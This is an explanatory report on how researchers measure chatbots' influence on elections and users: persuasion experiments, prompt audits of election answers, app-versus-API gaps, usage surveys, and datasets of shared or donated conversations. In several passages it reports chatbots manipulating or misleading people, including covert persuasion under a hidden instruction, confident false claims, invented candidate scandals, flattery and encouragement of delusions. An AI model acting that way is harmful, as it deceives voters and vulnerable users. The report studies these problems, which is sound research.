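| Hackenburg and colleagues, British policy issues | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Lin and colleagues, US presidential election | 1 month | About a third |
| *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, British policy issues | 5–10 months | 14% |

The last row represents a fall from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of the human persuaders in the same study fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. In a separate test, chatbots raised far more money for the charity Save the Children than professional fundraisers did, but about four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

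A lasting shift of 2 points is still remarkable for one conversation of about 14 minutes. It also means that a campaign would do best to reach people shortly before they vote, or repeatedly. Nobody in these studies had months of persuasive conversations, so the results don't show whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

### Persuasion in ordinary use

Velez and colleagues came closest to testing repeated exposure to a chatbot's arguments. In their experiment, one open argument about universal basic income had about ten times the effect of eight weeks of passing remarks. They recruited 3,160 participants by emailing nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants used a purpose-built chatbot app for four weeks before the experiment began, so that they would know and trust it. In the stealth group, a hidden instruction limited the chatbot's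 arguments to a sentence or two, at most once per conversation, and only when the conversation had already turned to a topic like jobs, money or taxes.

To illustrate the result, the researchers treated one survey question, on paying every adult $1,500 a month, as a ballot measure. The open argument shifted the vote by 21 percentage points, while the eight weeks of remarks shifted it by 1 point, too little to distinguish from no change.

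Velez and colleagues expected almost everyone in the stealth group to encounter the argument. After five weeks only a third had, so they added suggested topics and an economic news story to the app, which raised the figure to 60%. They were paying participants to hold at least ten conversations a week. A company that hid the same instruction in a commercial chatbot would probably reach its users more slowly.

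People who gave the chatbot more openings heard more arguments for or against UBI, but they were no more persuaded. The remarks may have been too short. In a typical conversation with a remark, the sentences that named UBI totaled 54 words, compared with 212 when the chatbot argued openly.

Some participants seem to have noticed. Those in the stealth group rated the app as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it, although they did not use it less during the experiment. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) found in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* that ChatGPT was worse at correcting people's economic misconceptions when they saw it as politically biased.

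The experiment may still understate what a determined company could do, because Velez and colleagues kept their instruction mild, tested one issue and did not retrain the model to persuade. In an earlier test on the same app, researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was instructed either to present social media favourably or to give a balanced view. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, about five times the effect of the UBI remarks, and more than half of the shift remained three weeks later. The topics differ, so the comparison is loose, but a slanted answer to a user's question may well have much more effect than an aside in a conversation about something else.

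### Who would talk to a campaign's bot?

In the laboratory-style studies, researchers paid people to talk to chatbots and instructed the chatbots to persuade them. They therefore estimated the effect of a persuasive conversation (e in the formula given earlier), but not the number of such conversations that would happen outside a study (N). Hackenburg and colleagues call this a "critical bottleneck". Most people do not want to spend nine minutes arguing about policy, especially not with a political campaign.

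Early evidence from campaign bots supports this objection. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group supporting the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, used a chatbot to text voters it had identified as undecided. According to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026), more than 1.1 million people received messages and just over 10,000, or about 1%, replied. If all 10,000 had had a full conversation and one in 25 had changed their vote, the rate at which Americans reported changing their intentions in the study by Lin and colleagues, the bot would have moved 400 votes. Many of the exchanges were presumably much shorter than a full conversation, and Taylor won easily.

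Companies that sell these bots are somewhat more optimistic. A partner at one of them, Vector Political, said in WNYC's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* that 5–10% of people respond and that 10–20% of those exchange ten or more texts. Even by those figures, at most one recipient in 50 has an exchange that long. Simon says in *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy* that the nightmare of AI skewing elections through mass persuasion "isn't even close". He is more concerned about a slow loss of trust in institutions.

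The usual reply to the objection about reach is that voters already take political questions to ChatGPT, Claude and other general assistants, so they don't need to answer a campaign's text. This at least partly answers the objection. Elections and voting made up only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in a week of September 2026, but the total is so large that this could still involve a lot of people.

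The 10-point shifts in the experiments do not carry over to general assistants, which are not normally instructed to persuade users. Velez and colleagues add that people who raise politics with a chatbot are probably the most politically engaged, and usually the hardest to persuade. But a voter who asks which candidate to choose, as Mia Taylor asked Claude in Los Angeles, is inviting advice and may be undecided. Neither the paid debates nor the passing remarks about UBI closely resemble her case.

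Current evidence suggests that campaign chatbots would change some people's minds if people engaged with them, but few do. People do engage with general assistants, whose effect on opinions depends on whether someone instructs or trains them to take a side. Velez and colleagues found that discreetly taking a side has little effect on each person, though they note that even such small effects could matter in a close election.

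### Arguments that opponents cannot hear

Participants in the experiments heard one side of an argument and gave their opinion immediately afterwards, with no reply from anyone. Vargiu and Nai point out that real voters encounter many competing messages, which is a good reason to expect smaller effects outside the laboratory. This reason is weaker for private messages, because opponents can answer a broadcast advertisement but not a message they never see. Voters will still see the opponent's general advertising, but nobody will answer the particular false claim that the chatbot made to them, so the experiments may be quite realistic in this one respect.

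The participants who talked to chatbots and debaters were not good at spotting false claims, which suggests that voters need outside correction. Argyle argues in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* that persuasion serves democracy only when people can consider reliable information about many positions. A voter can ask a second chatbot for the other side, but may not see the need after just hearing 22 confident claims.

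The worry about secrecy predates the experiments. In the 2023 Scientific American essay *How AI Could Take Over Elections*, a political scientist and a legal scholar imagined "Clogger", a machine that sends each voter individual messages solely to win votes. They expected much of its power to come from personal data, but later experiments found small gains from tailoring messages. Their warning that people would have no way of knowing the machine's strategies has held up better. The public knows how the Wisconsin bot introduced itself because someone shared a message with Wisconsin Public Radio, but most of what it told the 10,000 people who replied is unknown.

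Hackenburg and colleagues made a downloadable model as persuasive as GPT-4o, and it is small enough to run on modest equipment, so a campaign may not need a large AI company. If the campaign or its contractor ran the model itself, OpenAI or Google would have no chat log for a court or regulator to request, and only the campaign or contractor would have a complete record.

Researchers, too, have reasons to keep persuasive conversations private. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* includes published data and 24 sample conversations. The researchers withheld the other transcripts because they often contained personal information and someone could have used them to train a more persuasive AI.

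Velez and colleagues are more hopeful about detection. A chatbot can only persuade people through what it tells them, so regular prompt audits could show when its answers become more political. This should work for an assistant that anyone can use, but it would be harder with a bot that texts only undecided voters on a campaign's list, because researchers would first have to get onto the list.

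## Test prompts, surveys and web traffic

Researchers can learn a fair amount about chatbots without reading chat logs. They can test a chatbot with their own questions and grade the answers, survey people about how they use chatbots, or estimate how many people visit chatbot websites. They don't need a provider's permission to run a survey or buy traffic data, but a provider can make it hard to test its chatbot.

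### How a prompt audit works

With a prompt audit, researchers can estimate the fault rate, p in the earlier formula, for the questions they choose. They have to ask each question more than once because chatbots' answers vary. If a chatbot gives the wrong polling date 1% of the time, a researcher who asks 100 times still has a 37% chance of never seeing the mistake. Asking 300 times cuts that chance to about 5%. Spreading the questions over time also helps. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff at the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and graded the answers to 22 of the questions by hand. Many answers were reliable, but the chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current or described a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere.

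The choice of questions can matter even more. The American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, wrote 30 questions based on foreign propaganda and put them to six chatbots and four search engines, as Abu-Fadel (2026) describes in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*. One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a Kyiv monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. Huo (2026) reports in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* that the chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and did better than the search engines.

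*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results for questions about real news events that contained small false details. Models that had answered 88–96% of ordinary questions correctly answered only 19–70% of these correctly, and the model that did so most often accepted the false detail 64% of the time. Chatbots may do better with well-known propaganda because it has usually attracted published rebuttals that they can find. Ordinary users probably misremember details more often than they repeat Kremlin propaganda.

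### Two audits of news answers

The questions with false details were a side test in a larger audit. Every day for two weeks in February 2026, Suzgun and colleagues collected that day's articles from six BBC services (US and Canada, Arabic, Hindi, Russian, Turkish, and French for Africa). Google's Gemini 3 Flash turned the articles into 2,100 multiple-choice questions about specific facts. Six models with web search switched on answered 88% correctly.

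Gemini 3 Flash, which also wrote the questions, scored highest at 95.6%, but the researchers warn against reading much into small gaps at the top. GPT-5 scored 85%. In a one-day check without answer options, the models' combined score fell from 87% to about 70%, which is probably closer to what users experience.

Every model did worst in Hindi, where the average was 79%, compared with 89–91% for the other services. The models wrote fluent Hindi but often failed to find the Hindi article, and their answers cited English Wikipedia more than any Hindi news outlet. In one case, BBC Hindi had reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but the models found English sources that put the share at 10–12%. Suzgun and colleagues counted the higher figure as wrong, though they acknowledge that such answers can be defensible as general knowledge.

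A few months earlier, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) had reported a far worse figure. Journalists at 22 public service media organisations in 18 countries graded 2,709 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and found a significant problem in 45% of them.

The two audits' findings differ less than their headline figures. The broadcasters graded answers on accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of fact from opinion, so an answer with correct facts but no usable source could fail. Serious sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, while 20% had serious accuracy problems. The broadcasters also tested older models, and their journalists read whole answers, whereas the other audit checked which option the chatbot had picked.

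The broadcasters took their 30 main questions from real search queries, which makes the audit more realistic than most. But they told the chatbots to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible, which few ordinary users would do. Many of the broadcasters also lifted the technical blocks that normally keep chatbots off their websites.

### The German state elections of 2024

AlgorithmWatch, a research and campaign group based in Berlin, ran a much larger audit around the elections in Thuringia and Saxony on 1 September 2024 and in Brandenburg three weeks later. *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections* summarises the results. The group wrote 817 prompts on 14 topics, from voting dates to candidates' positions, and collected 598,717 answers from Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and two OpenAI models. That is more than 700 answers per prompt, enough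 to show that errors often recurred.

According to *Chatbots are still spreading falsehoods* (Marsh, 2024), graders could mark a response as a refusal or as inaccurate, incomplete, biased or harmful. They also noted whether it came with a warning to check other sources. "Harmful" covered answers that damaged someone's reputation with false statements, such as an invented scandal about a candidate.

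About 14% of GPT-4o's answers were inaccurate, compared with about 30% for the older GPT-3.5. For Gemini, the share was 45% before the first two elections and 60% before the third. The models often relied on outdated information. They also guessed, making up names for a new party, the Bündnis Sahra Wagenknecht, and merging candidates with other people of the same name. Copilot did best, with clear factual errors in only about 5–10% of its answers when it answered at all.

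Before the Brandenburg vote, AlgorithmWatch reported the problems it had found to the companies and then checked for changes. Safeguards in Microsoft's Copilot had blocked about 35% of the questions in August and blocked about 80% after the report. Copilot still let through many questions about parties and candidates, in some cases blocking only 2% of them. The researchers saw no change from Google or OpenAI.

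The researchers' software questioned Copilot through the same chatbot that voters used. Google and OpenAI had put up technical barriers to this, so the software questioned their models through APIs instead. Google objected that people normally use the Gemini app or website, and that nobody could reproduce the faulty answers there. AlgorithmWatch largely agreed in its final summary. Gemini's public chatbot was extremely effective at blocking election questions, so few voters would have seen the answers behind the 60% error rate. The rate was still reasonable to report, because companies also build Gemini into other products.

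The researchers also wanted to know whether voters asked the kinds of questions they were testing, so they sent Microsoft, Google and OpenAI the request described earlier. They modelled it on Article 40 of the DSA, which was not yet fully in operation. Microsoft, the only company known to have supplied figures, gave them monthly totals and counts for the four days around each election, which showed clear spikes. After a similar request about the 2025 federal election, Marsh learned that far more prompts mentioned the far-right party Alternative für Deutschland (AfD) than any other party.

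These counts were hard to interpret. Someone who types "AfD" into Copilot may want the party's manifesto, a rebuttal of it or the latest poll. AlgorithmWatch could not tell whether the spikes came from voters making up their minds or from people looking for the results. Keyword counts also miss questions like "who should I vote for on Sunday?", and they don't show how many people sent the prompts or what the chatbot answered.

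### Why the app and the API give different answers

A chatbot app adds several things to the underlying model, including hidden instructions from the provider, safety filters, search tools and stored facts about the user. Researchers who use an API can imitate some of these, but they don't know exactly what the provider has set up.

In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical prompts to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the API and the chatbot interface, using nine standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, social bias and flattery. Answers through the API were 3.4 percentage points more accurate on average. For ChatGPT, the gap was about as large as the one between GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4 when both ran through the API. Neither adding publicly circulated copies of the hidden instructions nor changing the available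 settings reliably closed the gap. Some of the gap may come from the models themselves, since providers don't normally reveal exactly which version is answering in the app.

A difference of three or four points would not change the conclusions of most audits. But the difference can be very large on subjects where a company has added special safeguards, as with Gemini and elections.

The difference between the app and the API can also change direction. Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges of Auditing*, put 50 patients' questions to two OpenAI models. With GPT-5.3, 98% of answers in ChatGPT encouraged the user to continue the conversation, compared with 71% through the API. With GPT-5.4, the figures were 67% in ChatGPT and 99% through the API. Researchers therefore can't measure the difference once and keep applying the same correction. The medical content varied less, but the sources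 varied a lot. Two GPT-5.4 answers to the same question shared only 11% of their cited web pages when one came from the app and the other from the API, compared with 17–18% when both came by the same route.

Researchers could avoid all this by testing the app itself, but that takes a long time. Wang and colleagues sent at most 150 queries every three hours to stay within the companies' limits and avoid looking like a bot. At that pace, AlgorithmWatch's collection would have taken about 500 days. By then the chatbots would have changed, often without notice. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) warns that silent updates can change a model even when its name stays the same.

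### Test accounts and real users

Wang and colleagues switched off memory and opened a fresh chat for every question. Pu and colleagues also took steps to keep earlier conversations from affecting the answers. This made their comparisons fair but their accounts unlike those of people who have used a chatbot for a year. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which identical prompts produced different answers from a bare model and from real users' ChatGPT or Gemini sessions.

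Researchers can give a test account an invented past, as in the persona studies described earlier, but an audit can cover only a few of the possible combinations of facts about a user. Even ten facts, each with three possible values, make 59,049 combinations. Without data from the provider, researchers also can't tell which combinations are common.

A regulator can at least test the differences it cares about most. In June 2026 Ofcom, which enforces the UK's Online Safety Act, announced that its staff would open accounts on chatbots including ChatGPT, Grok, Snapchat's My AI and the role-play app Talkie. Ofcom's *Transparency notice* (2026) says that some accounts would belong to fictional users aged 13 to 17 and others to fictional adults. Staff would follow a set protocol and record how each service handled sign-up, what safety controls it offered, and whether it produced harmful content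 for different kinds of user. Ofcom expected to finish by the end of 2026 and publish its findings shortly afterwards.

Ofcom staff can put the same prompts to both kinds of account to see whether a service treats a declared 14-year-old differently from an adult. The test cannot show how many real 14-year-olds type such prompts, or how many have signed up with a false date of birth. The test accounts will also be new, and a chatbot may behave differently towards a child who has confided in it for months.

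### Terms of service and a safe harbour

A university researcher who copied Ofcom's method could break chatbot providers' rules. Davidson and colleagues found that all five providers they examined prohibited some form of "platform abuse", which often included getting around a chatbot's safeguards. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek had rules against impersonating people or passing off a chatbot as human, while Google prohibited fake personas that mislead others. Anthropic also prohibited support for services that use deceptive techniques to distort behaviour, a rule that could affect psychologists who want to study persuasion with its models.

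Companies presumably wrote most of these rules with fraudsters and hackers in mind, but the rules can also cover an academic who tests whether a chatbot's safeguards work. Davidson and colleagues conclude that the rules would prohibit such research despite its importance. The terms can also change at any time, which is a problem for a project funded for three years.

One proposal is for policymakers and research institutions to press for a standard "Research Use" addendum that explicitly permits genuine research with ethical oversight. This would remove much of the guesswork, but the permission would still come from the company being studied.

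A legal safe harbour would go further by preventing a company from suing researchers or closing their accounts for breaking its terms, as long as the researchers met certain conditions, such as protecting personal data and reporting dangerous faults before publishing them. Researchers could then use fictional accounts and send the app automated questions with less fear of the consequences. The law would need a way to tell them apart from competitors copying the product and criminals posing as researchers.

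A safe harbour from lawsuits would not stop a company from blocking automated questions by technical means, as Google and OpenAI did in 2024, unless the law covered that as well. It would make audits easier and more realistic, but it would not give anyone access to users' conversations, so researchers would still have to guess what to ask.

### How many people use chatbots

Surveys and web traffic give a reasonable idea of how many people use chatbots. The figures differ partly because they count different things:

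| Source | Who counts as a user | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pew, 2026 | American adults who have ever used a chatbot | About half |
| Reuters Institute, 2025 | Respondents in six countries who use generative AI tools weekly | 34% |
| Eurostat, 2025 | People aged 16–74 in the EU who used generative AI in the past three months | Just under 33% |
| OECD, January 2026 | Monthly visitors to three chatbot websites, as a share of the population | 28% |

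Marsh cites the surveys by Pew and by Oxford's Reuters Institute, which studies journalism. The Reuters Institute surveyed people in Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US.

Surveys depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. Someone may forget a single use two months ago, or be embarrassed to say that they ask a chatbot for relationship advice. People also disagree about what counts as use. The OECD's *How people are using GenAI chatbots* points out that some of Eurostat's respondents may have counted the AI summaries that appear above Google results, while others may not realise those summaries come from AI. The people who agree to take a survey may also differ from those who don't.

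Surveys can show roughly what people use chatbots for, which traffic data cannot. The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report* found that 10% of respondents used chatbots for news in 2026, up from 7% a year earlier, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

Surveys are much worse at measuring answer quality. Suzgun and colleagues cite research in which about half of Americans who get news from chatbots said they had encountered information they believed was inaccurate. Some of them may have been wrong, and people can't report errors they didn't notice. In the persuasion experiments, participants' suspicions were almost unrelated to the number of false claims they had heard.

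The OECD analysts avoided relying on people's memories by using estimates from Similarweb, a company that tracks the browsing of a panel of several million people and combines this with statistics from websites and public sources. They divided the number of people who visited the ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini websites each month by the population, counting each person once even if they visited more than one site. Across the countries studied, the average share rose from about 18% in January 2025 to 28% in January 2026. In Singapore it rose from 36% to 63%.

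These figures leave out people who only use the apps, and any bias in Similarweb's panel or calculations carries over into them. They still match the surveys fairly well on which countries use chatbots most. The correlation with Eurostat's figures was 0.63, where 1 would be a perfect match.

Visit counts, however, don't show what people discuss with a chatbot or how long they talk. A student fixing a spreadsheet and a voter choosing a mayor each count as one visitor to the same website, even if one asks a single question and the other asks fifty.

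### Why multiplying the figures does not give exposure

Audits estimate how often chatbots give faulty answers, and surveys put a rough limit on the number of people who could have received one. Multiplying the two does not show how many people were misinformed. If 10% of a country's 50 million adults get news from chatbots, and an audit finds that 12% of answers about the news are wrong, it does not follow that chatbots have misinformed 600,000 people.

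But 12% is a share of answers, while the other figure counts people. If every question carried the same 12% risk of a wrong answer, someone who asked 20 questions would have a 92% chance of getting at least one. In practice, the risk varies between questions. The 12% might come from questions about obscure details in that morning's paper, while most users ask for football results. To calculate exposure, researchers need to know how often people ask each kind of question, and only the provider can count that directly. Companies sometimes publish broad shares. Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* (2024) reported that election-related activity made up under 0.5% of Claude's use that year and just over 1% shortly before the US vote. These figures do not separate questions about polling dates from requests to draft a campaign speech.

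AlgorithmWatch had both an error rate and a count of election-related prompts for Copilot, an unusual combination that allows a rough estimate of how many inaccurate answers people received. In September 2024, people in each state typed roughly 6,000 such prompts. If all of them were about voting procedures, Copilot would have blocked about 80% and answered about 1,200. At an error rate of 5–10%, 60 to 120 of those answers would have been inaccurate. If all the prompts were about the parties and candidates for which Copilot blocked only 2% of questions, it would have given about 290 to 590 inaccurate answers per state.

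Even this calculation assumes that Copilot made mistakes as often on voters' questions as on the researchers' own. The range, from 60 to 590, is wide mostly because it isn't known what people asked about. Microsoft could have narrowed it considerably by sorting the same prompts by topic.

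## Conversations that users publish or donate

Users can usually see and copy their own conversations, and some let outsiders read them. Researchers have obtained millions of real conversations by offering a free chatbot in return for the text, by collecting links that people had made public, and by asking people to hand over their histories. Researchers can then read what users typed and what the chatbot answered, which they can't learn from a survey or a prompt audit. But the people who let others read their conversations may differ a lot from those who don't.

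### A free chatbot in exchange for the text

One of the first large collections was LMSYS-Chat-1M. It contains a million conversations between about 210,000 users and 25 language models, all recorded through one website where visitors could try and compare models (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025, *ShareChat*). Many of those visitors were presumably testing the models rather than getting help with a problem of their own.

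The best-known collection is WildChat, from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute. The institute put two chatbots online, one running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and the other on GPT-4. Anyone could use them for free after agreeing that the institute could collect the conversations. According to *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), the institute did this because hundreds of millions of people were using AI models and outsiders knew very little about how.

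The institute recorded each conversation's text, time, and model, along with the user's country and state. It also stored a hash, which is a scrambled version of the user's internet address. The same address always produces the same hash, so researchers can link conversations that probably came from one person without seeing the address. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) used the country field to pick out 37,845 Australian conversations.

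WildChat now covers spring 2023 to July 2025. The public version has 3.2 million conversations, and the institute removed another 1.54 million that it had classified as toxic, according to *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026). Researchers who use the public version therefore miss about a third of the collection, the part where they would expect to find the most abuse and sexual content.

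The 3.2 million conversations also include a lot of repetition. The user-simulator paper removed about 330,000 exact duplicates, then another 759,000 conversations already included from an earlier release of WildChat. About a million of the rest were in English. Filtering these for frequently repeated seven-word phrases removed three quarters of them, leaving 248,000. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) describes a similar problem. It left out conversations from September 2024 onwards to avoid most of what it calls non-conversational activity. It also excluded 3,099 internet addresses that seemed to belong to shared networks or unusually heavy users, which removed 677,000 conversations. Apparently some people used the free access to run the same job thousands of times, so counting every row as a person chatting would distort the picture of what people want from a chatbot.

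WildChat is still useful for learning what kinds of conversation exist. In 2024 the Washington Post classified a random sample of 458 WildChat queries, according to Willison's *What do people really ask chatbots*. Creative writing and role play made up 21%, homework help 18%, searches and similar inquiries 17%, work 15% and coding 7%. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 3.3–3.9% of conversations in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M were political. The paper warns against treating any one collection as representative of AI use in general.

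The users had agreed to publication, but some still typed sensitive personal information. The institute ran software to remove names, email addresses and other identifying details before releasing the data. Other researchers later found sensitive information that the software had missed, and the institute removed more. Software can recognise an email address fairly easily, but it has more trouble with a user who describes their employer, their town and an unusual illness in three different messages.

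### Links that users made public

Most large chatbots have a share button that creates a web page with a copy of the conversation. Anyone with the address can open the page. People post these addresses on X, Reddit and Discord, and web archives save copies of some of the pages.

Yan and colleagues searched the Internet Archive, the largest of these archives, for addresses in the format that each chatbot uses for shared conversations. They opened each page with an automated browser and saved its contents. Their dataset, ShareChat, contains 142,808 conversations from April 2023 to October 2025. ChatGPT accounts for 102,740 of them, the search chatbot Perplexity for 17,305, Grok for 14,415, Gemini for 7,402 and Claude for 946.

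Shared conversations come from the products that people use, whereas WildChat's users typed into a plain window built by researchers. A shared Grok page includes the sources that Grok showed its user, so Yan and colleagues could count them. Grok's answers cited posts on X 40,624 times and Wikipedia 12,507 times. Perplexity's most common source was English Wikipedia, followed by Reddit and the US National Institutes of Health. A regulator interested in where voters get their information would want this kind of count for all conversations, not only the shared ones.

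A larger and more recent collection, *sharetrawl* (2026), contained 244,484 conversations from nine chatbots by September 2026. 31% of the links came from ShareChat's list. Its maintainer searches for new links every week and deliberately keeps harmful conversations, which other collections often remove. An AI model classified 6.15% of the conversations as harmful, most often for misinformation. The rate was 10.4% for Grok and 4.1% for ChatGPT.

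Shared conversations don't show that Grok is two and a half times as likely to misinform its users. The maintainer points out that people share "what is interesting, impressive, funny, or outrageous". If Grok has a reputation for outrageous answers, people may seek them out and post the results. Grok's users also ask more about news and politics, where there is more to get wrong.

The Washington Post used the same source for an analysis of ChatGPT in November 2025. Its reporters downloaded shared conversations from the Internet Archive and analysed 47,000 of them, dating from June 2024 to August 2025. According to Slashdot's summary, *Analyzing 47,000 ChatGPT Conversations Shows Echo Chambers, Sensitive Data* (2025), people discussed their emotions, role-played or sought social contact with the chatbot in about 10% of the conversations. A professor of medicine at the University of California,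 San Francisco, gave four of ChatGPT's health answers a failing grade and four others a perfect score.

The Post also found that ChatGPT began its replies with some version of "yes" or "correct" almost ten times as often as with "no" or "wrong". On its own, this is weak evidence for the common complaint that the chatbot flatters people, because people ask many questions whose right answer is yes, and may prefer to share conversations in which the chatbot agreed with them.

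### When users did not know the link was public

Some of the people in these collections probably did not know that strangers would read what they wrote. A user who presses the share button may want to send a recipe to a friend or a contract to a colleague. In 2025, security researchers discovered that shared conversations were appearing in search engine results. After a public outcry, the companies worked to have the pages removed from the results, but copies remained in web archives.

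*Chatbot Confessions*, by Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues, measured how much private information had become public this way. In August 2025 the researchers collected shared ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini conversations that search engines had listed and web archives had saved. They deleted the chatbots' answers, replaced details such as email addresses and phone numbers with codes, and used a language model to search the users' messages for private information. Of 100,342 conversations, 8,131 (8%) posed a privacy risk. Of these, about half contained details that identified the user and 40% revealed a location. Financial details, health information, and passwords or other access codes each appeared in 3–4%.

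Long conversations were 2.5 times as likely as short ones to pose a risk, and 60% of the disclosures in the longer conversations came in the last quarter of the conversation. The researchers suspect that people become less careful as they go on. Alternatively, people may have to supply the details at the end, when the chatbot is ready to fill in the letter or form they came for.

The 8% figure is approximate, since the software's judgements matched those of human experts 77.5% of the time. It also leaves out some of the information people might most want to keep private. Mollaeefar and colleagues did not count religion, political opinions or sexual orientation as separate categories, because people mostly reveal these indirectly, which is hard to detect reliably. A conversation in which someone worked out how to vote could therefore have counted as harmless.

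The Post described a man who asked ChatGPT to help him write to his ex-wife about seeing their children. The conversation included names and locations, though the ex-wife and children had not shared anything. Journalists can learn about a chatbot from such a conversation without printing it, and the Post's article is probably a better guide to private ChatGPT use than most of what outsiders had at the time. But copying the full text into a dataset that others can download makes the mistake of sharing it harder to undo.

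Yan and colleagues had approval from a university ethics board and argue that users created the links voluntarily. They removed names and other identifying details and prohibit attempts to identify the users. sharetrawl goes further in one respect, by letting people ask for a conversation to be deleted and then erasing it from earlier versions of the dataset too. Deletion helps only people who know that their conversations are in the dataset.

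### How data donation works

Donating data takes more effort than using a free chatbot or clicking a share button, but donors know who is asking for their conversations and why.

The user first obtains a copy of the conversations. Several chatbots have an export function, which typically produces a file with the whole history. In the EU, users also have a legal right to their own data. If there is no convenient export, donors can copy individual conversations or take screenshots. Some researchers instead provide a browser plug-in, such as ShareLM, that lets people contribute conversations as they have them.

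Next, the donor removes anything they do not want to share. A well-designed tool helps by finding and removing names, addresses and phone numbers on the donor's own computer before anything is uploaded. The donor can then review the result, delete whole conversations and decide whether to submit the rest. Someone with two years of daily chats is unlikely to check them all, so it is important that the software filters well. Researchers who build such tools also risk trouble with the companies. *Grounding AI Policy* (Nicholas, 2024), a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, proposes protecting them.

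Donation has a large advantage over the other methods because a donated history can show what the same person asked over months. A shared link shows a single conversation, and WildChat's hashed addresses only roughly connect several. Researchers can also give donors a questionnaire about their age, politics or mental health. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) compares studies of the whole population of users to satellite images of a continent, which show forests and cities but not life on the streets. Researchers need a person's history to find out, for example, whether someone who began by asking about a headache ended up talking to the chatbot every night.

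### What donors have revealed

In 2025, Hwang and colleagues collected 553 donated conversations with companion chatbots, which are designed to act as friends, partners or fictional characters. Of these, 496 came from Character.AI and 57 from Replika. In a second study, 110 people talked once a week for four weeks to a chatbot that ran on GPT-4.1 and remembered earlier sessions. These sessions produced another 386 conversations.

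*When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) used both sets to examine how companion chatbots respond when users are vulnerable. It first excluded donated conversations that were too short or were role play unconnected to the user's real life. This left 47 of the 57 Replika conversations but only 98 of the 496 from Character.AI, so a collection of a few hundred donations may contain far fewer that suit a specific research question.

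Users of Character.AI talk to characters that other users have created, each with its own instructions. The donated conversations also did not include these instructions, so if a character encouraged an unhealthy dependence, researchers could not tell whether its creator had asked for that or the company's model had done it unprompted. The paper therefore treats differences between Replika, Character.AI and the GPT-4.1 chatbot as differences between datasets, which seems right given how differently the conversations were collected.

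Stanford researchers studying delusional conversations gathered their material partly through the Human Line Project, which supports people who report psychological harm from chatbots. Recruiting in this way makes sense for a rare problem. A researcher who asked the general public for donations might read thousands of histories before finding one person who had come to believe something bizarre with a chatbot's encouragement. The long histories of people who did can show how such a conversation develops, what the user said first, and whether the chatbot ever objected. (Some cases of this kind have led to lawsuits.)

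Researchers can't tell from these histories how common such delusions are, because everyone who came through a support group had already been harmed, or thought they had. It is also hard to tell which of the chatbot's behaviors led to harm without conversations from people who raised similar ideas and were not harmed. If the chatbot flattered all the harmed users, for example, it may have flattered everyone else as well.

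A donation study in *Nature Human Behaviour* had 237 donors and corrected its results for selection. A sample of that size is enough to describe common uses, but a problem that affects 1% of users would affect only two or three donors on average.

### Why more conversations do not cure selection bias

Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations in a month, of which 20,000, or 2%, are sexual. Researchers try to estimate that share in three ways. They draw a random sample of 1%, they ask for donations, and they look at a free, anonymous chatbot. People are embarrassed to donate sexual conversations, so only 0.25% of those arrive, compared with 1% of the others. On the anonymous chatbot it is the other way round, because people go there for things they would rather not type into their own account, and researchers get 4% of the sexual conversations. (All these numbers are invented.)

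| Method | Sexual conversations collected | Other conversations collected | Apparent share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 200 | 9,800 | 2% |
| Donation | 50 | 9,800 | 0.5% |
| Anonymous free chatbot | 800 | 9,800 | 7.5% |

The researchers with the anonymous chatbot report fifteen times the rate of those who asked for donations, although nobody has made a mistake in counting. In general:

**Apparent share = s × r ÷ (s × r + 1 − s)**

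Here s is the true share, and r is the probability that a sexual conversation enters the collection divided by the probability that any other conversation does. In the donation case r is 0.25, and in the anonymous case it is 4. The formula does not include the size of the collection. Ten times as many donations would produce 500 sexual conversations out of 98,500, which is still 0.5%, so the margin of error would shrink but the estimate would be just as wrong.

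If researchers knew r, they could work backwards to the true share. They rarely know it, because measuring it requires a comparison with the conversations they did not get. Instead, they usually have to correct for things they can observe about the donors, such as age. Suppose 80% of donors are under 30, compared with 40% of all users, and 10% of the younger donors but only 2% of the older ones use the chatbot for emotional support. The raw share among donors is 8.4%. Weighting, which counts each age group in proportion to its share of all users, lowers the estimate to 5.2%.

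Weighting by age works if the younger donors are like other young users. It doesn't correct for a 25-year-old who withholds her history because it is full of conversations about her depression. Researchers could get some idea of who is missing by briefly asking people who decline to donate how they use chatbots, but people who won't share a conversation may not want to describe it either.

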